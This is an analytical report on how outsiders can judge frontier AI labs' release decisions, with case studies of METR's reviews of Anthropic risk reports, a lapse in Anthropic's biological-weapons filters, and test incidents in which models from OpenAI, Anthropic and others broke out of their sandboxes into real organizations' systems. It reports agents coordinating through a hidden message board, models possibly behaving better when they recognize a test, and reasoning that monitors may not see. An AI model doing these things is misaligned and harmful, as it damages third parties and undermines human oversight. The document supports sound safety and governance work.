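OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its decision. It said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. It lacked a definitive test of independence, yet went ahead without the extra safeguards. That could be reasonable if the indirect tests gave a clear answer, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the experts' reasoning.

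California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The complaint against OpenAI could be correct even though no harm is known, and a breach wouldn't prove that the release was dangerous.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A law like that gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because those are harder to violate.

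### Proposals for stricter rules

Some AI companies now say they want tougher laws. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to go further than SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it.

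Sacks has a point, because Anthropic can afford paperwork and evaluators that a small competitor can't. Exempting smaller companies, as California does, would reduce this problem. But his objection is about who would benefit from the rules, and evaluators inside a lab could still learn things that aren't in any published report. In the imagined release, they might hear the engineer's warning before launch, when nobody yet knows whether an attack will follow. They would need the power to report what they heard, since the lab could otherwise ignore them.

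### Who can see what

Governments sometimes get access that the public doesn't. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 let the US government assess the model's abilities before the public launch. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees can read the full risk reports. The company has to disclose each redaction in the public version, but the explanation may be very general. The table shows who can usually see each part of a release decision.

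| Part of the decision | What anyone can read | What only reviewers or officials see | What nobody outside usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Safety frameworks from the leading US labs | Frameworks that companies send to EU regulators but don't publish | How staff interpret an unclear rule before a launch |
| Tests | Results in system cards and risk reports | Private evidence, such as the supplement that Anthropic gave METR | Tests and early results that the lab left out of its reports |
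| Reasons | Anthropic's company-wide risk-benefit determination and any reasons OpenAI publishes for a major deployment | Justifications for individual models under the EU code | Alternatives that the decision makers considered and rejected |
| Objections | Published comments from outside reviewers | Confidential details behind those comments | Internal criticism that the decision makers overruled |
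| Incidents | Incidents that labs choose to disclose, sometimes with details removed | Reports of critical safety incidents to California | Near misses that no law requires the lab to report |

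## Lab decisions that outsiders have examined

METR has seen some of the private evidence behind Anthropic's risk reports, so it can check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from what the company knew. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with that rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

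### A survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests no longer showed much about its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

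One of those five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's updated review. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. An employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw a 0.1% chance would both have picked "unlikely", so even 16 reassuring answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

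The follow-up conversations could also move the result in only one direction. Anthropic questioned the employees whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too, because one table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

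METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but that it needed an argument. Anthropic also treated full automation as the point of danger, but progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the general direction, if AI systems ran all the experiments.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that Anthropic's report lacked. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. A few months of use is weak evidence about the risk of a very rare catastrophe, but it is much stronger evidence about what a model can do, because many people were trying to get useful research out of Opus 4.6 and a success would have been hard to miss. METR wrote that it would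 probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

The later evidence helps show whether the model was dangerous, but it can't show that Anthropic had good grounds for its rating in February, and METR did not use it that way. METR rated the rigor of each argument separately from its agreement with each claim, so readers can see "Agree" beside "Significant issue(s)". If METR had given a single overall grade, readers could easily have missed the weakness of the survey because of the model's harmless record.

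### METR's other reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments twice before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against people's wishes in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the risk report's full text, a draft of its internal review, and answers in writing and in interviews. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

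METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice misaligned reasoning, since a model might not write such reasoning down. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

Those revisions improved the report, but they also removed evidence of how Anthropic had first reasoned. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it received and one of the corrected version it expects. METR tells readers to refer to the first review, which is the right choice for judging a decision because the original argument is closer to what the decision makers had when they decided.

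In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible". It considered several supporting claims weak, partly because the model might have behaved better when it recognized a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. Its confidence in the rating depended partly on results. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

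METR did each of these reviews by agreement with the company whose arguments it was checking, and no regulator appointed it. For the May review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it didn't use the veto or remove anything. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

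The reviews also came too late to affect a release. Customers had been using Opus 4 for five months by October 2025, and they were already using Opus 4.6 when METR began its 2026 reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews. That could mean the risks were low, or that companies tend to invite reviewers when they expect to do well, and three is too few to tell.

METR's *Progress Report* (May 2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. An assessment like this, which doesn't start from a company's own argument, can find dangers that the company left out of its report.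 But it describes the industry as a whole and doesn't show whether any particular release was a reasonable decision.

### The filters that were not running

Anthropic's February report contained a mistake that the company did not know about. Its models are supposed to run with filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges.

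A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a weapon. It thought such a person could probably have been hired for red-teaming, which involves trying to get dangerous answers from a model.

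Anthropic then searched for misuse by having one of its models read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

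This is good evidence against widespread misuse. It is weaker evidence against one careful attacker, because staff never saw conversations that the model failed to flag. The red-teaming sample is also small. All 30 sampled conversations were harmless, but by the rule of three, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still have been harmful. This matters because Anthropic had named red-teaming as a job an attacker might take.

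Although it found no harm, Anthropic changed the rating it had given itself in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". It was also the right decision, because the filters had already been off for about nine months when Anthropic wrote the February report. The company was correcting its description of the risk at that time, not reacting to a later result. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had led to real danger, but the rating has to cover what contractors could have done, not only what the search could show they had done.

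Anthropic's ignorance of the problem doesn't excuse the February rating. By Anthropic's own account, the report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Sending a forbidden request through one of them would probably have revealed the problem. Anthropic sensibly concluded from the discovery that other, similar problems had become more likely.

The August report described another failure on the same platforms. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to its models. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed the route the same day and said nobody had taken customer data or the models themselves.

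The company also raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins described below. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but was less certain than before. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to check the draft against internal records, and published the model's review. According to the review, staff had disagreed about raising the risk level, with senior people on both sides. The review also criticized Anthropic for completely removing an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Outsiders rarely see this kind of criticism, but a review by a company's own model is hardly independent.

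### Break-ins during security tests

To measure hacking ability, a lab gives a model a fictional target and asks it to break in and retrieve hidden information. The lab usually switches off some of the safeguards in the customer version to see what the model can do without them. Before such a test, as before a release, the lab has to decide whether its remaining protections are good enough. In 2026, several labs learned that their models had left the exercise and entered the systems of real organizations.

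On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started searching its own test records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

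In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August, after gathering records for METR and discovering that it had not searched some of them. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test before its release. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew this in March, when METR took some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's statement about public use was still true, but the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody had searched the test records. The break-in did support METR's suspicion that Anthropic had missed other misbehavior.

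Anthropic was also too reassured by one result. In July it noted that the newest of its three models had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real. It called the overall pattern grounds for "cautious optimism", but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. For the September assessment, its researchers restarted the model from different points in the record to see what else it might have done. In most of these runs the model kept attacking, so Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

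A lab can rerun an AI model's decision to check whether good behavior was typical or happened only once, which nobody can do with a chief executive's decision. The lab should run this check before treating the behavior as a sign of safety.

### What the figure of 141,006 counts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which, it said, Claude "could have obtained internet access". Readers have interpreted this phrase differently. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the models had unintended access 141,006 times, but it could also mean that Anthropic searched every run in which it could not rule out access. Congressman Greg Casar asked which period, models and types of test the figure covered, and later complained that Anthropic had not fully answered (Casar, 2026).

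Only six of the runs in that figure involved a break-in. The figure also leaves out the January incident, so it is not a complete count of the risky runs.

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one per 23,500, but this rate could badly understate how often a connected model attacks real targets. If only 1,000 of the runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%, 141 times as high. Four of the six break-ins happened in attempts at the same exercise against the same organization, so the six are not independent.

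Outsiders would need to know how many runs had an open connection, and how many of those somebody checked at the time, to judge how careful Anthropic was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports part of this. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterward. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

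### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, an internal team saw signs that AI agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

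In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Within days, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company made the connection to the break-in a day later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and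 was told they had already been canceled.

There is a good case that staff should have stopped the test on June 27, even without hindsight from the break-in. The test was safe only if the agents were isolated, and staff had just learned that they were not. But to judge the employees themselves, outsiders would need to know what instructions staff had about stopping a test and whether anyone had told them what the other team saw in May.

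The decision to resume testing in July is a different kind of failure, because the leaders who made it lacked information that other people at OpenAI had. A company can't claim ignorance of something its own staff reported, so the fault lies mainly in how OpenAI passed warnings along, and less in the choice those leaders made with what they knew.

Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped by finding and using an unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. This difference may favor Anthropic's models, but it counts against the company, because checking that the internet is switched off is an ordinary precaution, while a lab can't easily protect a test from a flaw that nobody has discovered. Anthropic accepts that careful checks before the tests would have helped.

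| Failure | Time before the lab knew | What led the lab to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' unauthorized access to Anthropic's models | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
| OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems | About nine days, though warnings began in late May | OpenAI's own alarm, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Up to about three months | A search that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure |
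| Anthropic's fourth break-in | About seven months | Gathering records for METR |

In all four cases, something outside the lab helped reveal the failure. As with near misses, a lab that had reported no break-ins by early July might not have looked for any.

Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

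### Whether outsiders judged conduct or damage

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand full records of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

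The investigators examined the models' behavior rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning in May. The scope also excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. METR could therefore explain how the agents worked together, but it did not assess whether staff should have stopped the test.

METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. The company invited the investigators back twice when they had questions or found gaps in their data. Even so, one reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like the NTSB's. After the Washington collision, the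 NTSB examined the FAA's decisions as well as the flights. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable examination of the company's decisions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR could allow an outside review of how the company made a safety decision. The agreement gives METR records from beyond the period of the break-ins and lets employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

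On August 10, Rep. Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about possible negligence, asking mostly about its conduct. They asked whether anyone had warned the company, whether it had checked its partner's test environment, who was monitoring the models, and when it had learned of each incident (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A careful lab could have answered these questions well even after a bad result.

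In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behavior, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. The letter asked why the models' written reasoning was enough to support that claim, and pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning unreliable. In September, after more tests, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' written reasoning.

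The letter also included a request for Anthropic to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. No lab could honestly promise that outcome. A commitment to check every test environment before use would be easier to keep and easier for Congress to verify.

In September, Casar criticized Anthropic mainly for noticing the incidents so late and disclosing so little. He wrote that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. This is a criticism of Anthropic's process, and the company's account of its monitoring largely supports it.

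News coverage also focused mostly on conduct. Axios asked whether labs' testing environments and safeguards could keep pace with their models, and The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) promised to say what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

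Damage may have had more influence on which failures people noticed. The Next Web considered the missing biological filters the most serious item in Anthropic's August report, but found that most coverage led with the rating for misaligned models, which had risen because of the break-ins. Casar's September letter came 19 days after that report and did not mention the filters, though its subject was cybersecurity. The filter gap lasted longer than any of the break-ins and could have caused much worse harm, but it had no known victim.

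Regulators have not yet published a judgment. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. It is too early to know whether either regulator will give more weight to the labs' precautions or to the harm.

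### Whether candor was punished

Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and critical letters and official inquiries followed. A lab that never searched its records would not have received such letters, so the response could discourage other companies from looking, although Anthropic has urged them to run similar searches.

But Casar's objection was that Anthropic had disclosed too little. He cited OpenAI's longer technical report as an example and asked Anthropic to match it. That kind of criticism benefits the more open company, at least by comparison. OpenAI also had less choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

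Nobody can say how much candor harmed either company. The inquiries may have been a response to the break-ins themselves, and might have been harsher if someone else had revealed the break-ins. The natural comparison is with labs that had similar failures and kept quiet, but outsiders don't know which labs those are.

Other judges could copy how Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's August report. He was grateful for the disclosures and thought somewhat better of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He also used them to question the company's claim that it would notice if its models misbehaved. Both reactions make sense, because admitting a failure is evidence of honesty even when the failure itself is evidence of weak monitoring.

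A reviewer's wish not to punish candor can also affect the review. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted its report on the OpenAI investigation, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can therefore trust the report's specific findings more than its tone.

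Aviation deals with this problem by protecting people who report inadvertent violations, except after an accident. By that standard, a lab that reported something like the filter gap would get some protection, but a lab whose models broke into other organizations would still be accountable to them. METR has proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents clearly violate people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every lab had to keep and share such records, a lab that admitted a failure would no longer stand out.

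## What record would allow a fair judgment

To work out what each lab knew, the outsiders who examined these cases had to rely on summaries, interviews and logs that the lab chose to share. A lab could make this much easier by keeping a record of each major release decision at the time. Staff would write most of the record before launch and add to it while the model is in use.

### The decision and its alternatives

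The record would start with a dated memo of a few pages in which the lab states what it decided, what evidence it relied on, and why it thought the benefits justified the remaining risk. After an accident, outsiders could check whether the reasons the lab gives are the ones it had before the launch.

Without a memo, even basic facts can be hard to establish. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that people often write AI safety cases after development to justify a system, and rarely use them throughout its life to reduce dangers. A memo should therefore identify which version of the safety case the decision makers read, and when they read it.

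Dates also show how long safety teams had to consider test results before a release. Labs would disclose this under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. For some past releases, teams had only hours or days.

The memo should also list the options the decision makers considered, including delay. Releasing a model can be better than shelving it but worse than waiting two weeks for another test. If the lab gives a rough estimate of the benefits, risks and cost of each option, outsiders can see whether it compared real alternatives or only looked for reasons to launch.

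Labs also have to choose what to compare a risk with. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lab should argue that using a model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. This makes sense for a single decision, because those systems exist whatever the lab does. But if every lab compares itself with the riskiest model on the market, each can add a little risk and still pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a similar "ratcheting" effect when labs compare test scores only with those of other models. The memo should give the total risk as well as the added risk.

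### Tests, forecasts and dissent

A test plan with thresholds, written before the tests, lets outsiders check that the lab didn't change the thresholds after seeing its scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for labs to state which results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered those criteria publicly or with a credible third party. A lab can still change its interpretation later if it discloses the change.

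Labs rarely did this in 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, but none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

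The format of a test can matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI's report used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which models had to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the easier format may have hidden an improvement in a dangerous ability, and a lab that chose the format after seeing both results could choose the one with the more reassuring result.

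The plan should also explain what the lab decided not to test. Delaney and colleagues point out that readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an unintended gap. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, which explained that the model's limited ability to act independently made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

The record should include the lab's probabilities for several events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether someone publishes a way around the safeguards. Outsiders can use these to check how well the lab predicts what its models and users will do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already includes predictions about the next three to six months, but labs can make them in words. A prediction such as "some improvement is likely" fits almost any result, so outsiders can't score it as they could a forecast of 70%.

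The lab should also record serious objections and its answers to them, so that outsiders can see whether anyone with relevant knowledge warned against the release and whether the reply dealt with the warning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks labs to report notable disagreements about the results and how the lab handled them. Delaney and colleagues want each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. This is useful, but an author who believes a model is safe may write a weaker objection than a colleague who believes it is dangerous. The people who disagreed should write their own objections, or at least approve the summary.

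### Decision makers, withdrawal and near misses

Outsiders also need to know who made the decision and who could have blocked it. Google DeepMind's framework allows an external release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate, according to Stelling and colleagues. That phrase could describe a committee of safety specialists or a single executive with a commercial interest in the release.

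The record should state what the decision makers stood to gain. Many people at a lab own shares in it, so disclosing shares may not distinguish one decision maker from another. A bonus that depends on launching by a certain date is more informative. Reviewers would know whose reasoning to examine most closely, though the bonus wouldn't prove that anyone decided badly.

Before launch, the lab should also write down what would make it restrict or withdraw the model, so that outsiders can later check whether it kept to those conditions. Delaney and colleagues propose that when new evidence undermines the safety case for an internal model, the lab should submit an updated one within 14 days. Two weeks is a long time if criminals are already using the model, so the lab should also say what it will do in the meantime. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't withdraw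 the model, so it needs a stronger case before release.

The last part of the record is a log of near misses and an account of how hard the lab looked for them. Delaney and colleagues recommend a deliberately low threshold for including model misbehavior, because the purpose is to reveal warning signs. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests introducing controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the organization detects them and recovers.

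A lab's log of near misses is much easier to interpret if the lab also reports how many deliberately planted incidents its staff caught. Suppose the log lists four near misses. If staff caught eight of ten planted incidents, the true number is probably around five. If they caught only one of ten, it could be around 40. These estimates are rough, because ten is a small sample and real incidents may be harder to notice than planted ones. The log should also state how many records staff searched and how.

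Governments could collect these logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses reporting systems in other fields that cover near misses, such as NASA's confidential aviation system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for assessing AI incident reporting.

### Who would examine the record

Auditors could examine the parts of the record that a lab can't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of this kind.

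Judging a release decision properly requires at least the second level. At this level, auditors spend months examining release checklists, records of decisions and warnings staff raised with managers. They interview staff to learn whether the lab works as its documents describe, and they repeat some of its tests. They could confirm, for example, that the lab followed its own release procedure, but could still miss a sophisticated fraud.

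At the third level, auditors review major decisions as they happen and can investigate anything in the company. The fourth level is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a company with great resources. Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible in January 2026. They recommend the first level as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

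*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes something narrower, which is that outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. These reviewers would mainly use the parts of the record that correspond to promises in the framework. No proposal covers the whole record, and each has a different limit.

| Proposal | Parts of the record it covers best | Main limit |
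|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Thresholds, near-term predictions, disagreements | Covers only one kind of chemical and biological test |
| Delaney and colleagues | Reasons for using a model, counterarguments, misbehavior logs | Designed for models used inside a company |
| Brundage and colleagues | Access to decision records and past incidents | Auditors may find little if the lab wrote little down |
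| *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* | Whether the lab did what it promised | A vague promise is easy to keep |

The options a lab rejected and the decision makers' personal interests get less attention. Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, which labs could adapt for the people who approve releases.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

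A lab that keeps the only copy of its memo could rewrite it after an accident. The simplest protection is to give a copy to a third party, such as an auditor or a government AI institute, before launch. The third party records when it received the copy and keeps it unchanged.

If the memo is too sensitive to hand over, the lab can publish its cryptographic hash instead. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code. Nobody can work backward from the code to the memo, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. When the lab later shows the memo to a reviewer, the reviewer can calculate the hash again and check that it matches the published one, which would show that the memo hasn't changed since the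 hash was published.

If a memo's hash matches the one the lab published earlier, the memo existed at that time and has not changed since. The match doesn't show that the memo is honest or complete. A lab could also prepare ten memos with different risk estimates, publish all ten hashes, and later reveal only the memo that looks best. To prevent this, it should publish one numbered hash for each decision. It should also add a long random string to each memo before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise work out the contents of a short memo by hashing every likely text.

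A hash also doesn't prevent a lab from losing an embarrassing memo, so depositing the file itself is better where possible. A lab can do both.

### Reviewing decisions without knowing the result

To avoid outcome bias, reviewers could judge a decision soon after the lab makes it, before anyone knows how the release will turn out. They would receive the record as it stood on the day of the decision and write down their verdict. If an accident followed, an inquiry could start from that verdict.

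For an outcome-blind review of older decisions, someone other than the reviewers would have to remove anything in the record that reveals the result. This works poorly for well-known models, because reviewers may recognize them from their abilities. It is more practical for internal releases and changes to safeguards, which outsiders seldom hear about.

Reviewers of a release also need a way to settle disagreements, and they could use Reed and colleagues' procedure. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three discussed the differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them. A lab could comment on a review in the same way, provided its comments didn't mention how the release turned out.

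An outsider should choose which decisions to review, most of them at random. Suppose a lab makes 40 important safety decisions in a year and four are seriously flawed. If reviewers examine eight at random, they have about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four, because the chance of missing them all is (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 39%. If each flawed decision has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, an inquiry held only after disasters would have about an 8% chance of examining any of the four.

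Random sampling also shows what ordinary decisions look like. After a disaster, investigators may discover that the lab overruled an objection. If the lab overruled objections in 30 of its 40 decisions, and most of those decisions were sound, the overruled objection is weak evidence on its own that the lab decided badly.

The lab must not be able to remove decisions from the list. Numbering them in order would make gaps visible. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards against selective disclosure, such as sampling logs at random and giving employees protected ways to report what is missing. They also think auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

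### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the lab in the imagined release recorded five forecasts before launch. The table gives the Brier score for each, 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the lab gave to what happened. Lower scores are better.

| Event | Lab's forecast | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a general way around the safeguards within 60 days | 20% | No | 0.08 |
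| The filters wrongly block more than 1% of ordinary requests in the first month | 30% | Yes | 0.98 |
| The safeguards stop at least 95% of attacks in a new outside test | 90% | Yes | 0.02 |
| A rival releases a model with similar hacking ability within six months | 60% | Yes | 0.32 |
| The model scores above 80% on a new hacking test within six months | 40% | No | 0.32 |

The scores add up to 1.72, for an average of 0.344. Someone who answered 50% every time would have averaged 0.5, so the lab seems to have done fairly well.

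But the average depends heavily on single events. If the filters had worked better, the second score would have been 0.18 and the average 0.184. If the safeguards had failed the outside test, the third score would have been 1.62 and the average 0.664, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Even a perfect forecaster could look bad on five questions. If all five probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the lab would still have about a 27% chance of scoring worse than 0.5. With 100 forecasts of the same kind, that chance would fall below 0.1%. A lab could collect that many in a year or two by making several for each release and each change to its safeguards.

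Labs should not choose all the questions themselves, because they could pick easy ones. Reviewers could write some and put the same questions to several labs, which would also make scores easier to compare. Even a long run of good scores on common events would not prove that the lab's 2% estimate for a serious attack was right.

### One release, judged twice

With a full record, reviewers could judge the imagined release before knowing whether the criminals succeeded. Suppose they found the following.

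| Part of the record | What reviewers find | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | The lab wrote it a week before launch and estimated a 2% chance of a serious attack within a year | Clear, but the estimate leaves out the engineer's warning |
| Options | Full release, release to vetted security firms, or a two-week delay | The lab rejected the delay only because it had announced the launch date |
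| Test plan | The lab would hold the release if more than 5% of 400 attacks succeeded, and 12 did (3%) | Sound, and the lab kept to it |
| Forecasts | Five, with no results yet | Too early to score |
| Dissent | An engineer warned that nobody had tried splitting an attack into small, harmless-looking requests | The lab promised to test this after launch, which did not answer the warning |
| Decision maker | The chief executive, whose bonus depended on launching that month | A reason to look closely at why the lab rejected the delay |
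| Withdrawal | Only vetted firms would keep access if a known way around the safeguards stayed open for 24 hours | Specific enough to check later |
| Near misses | None logged, but staff caught only four of ten planted incidents | Weak evidence of safety |

The engineer estimated a 25% chance that split requests would work, and thought that if they did, the risk of a serious attack would be 10% instead of 2%. If the reviewers find these estimates reasonable, the overall risk was 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. A two-week test would have shown whether the method worked, and if it did, the lab could have fixed the problem before launch, bringing the risk back to about 2%.

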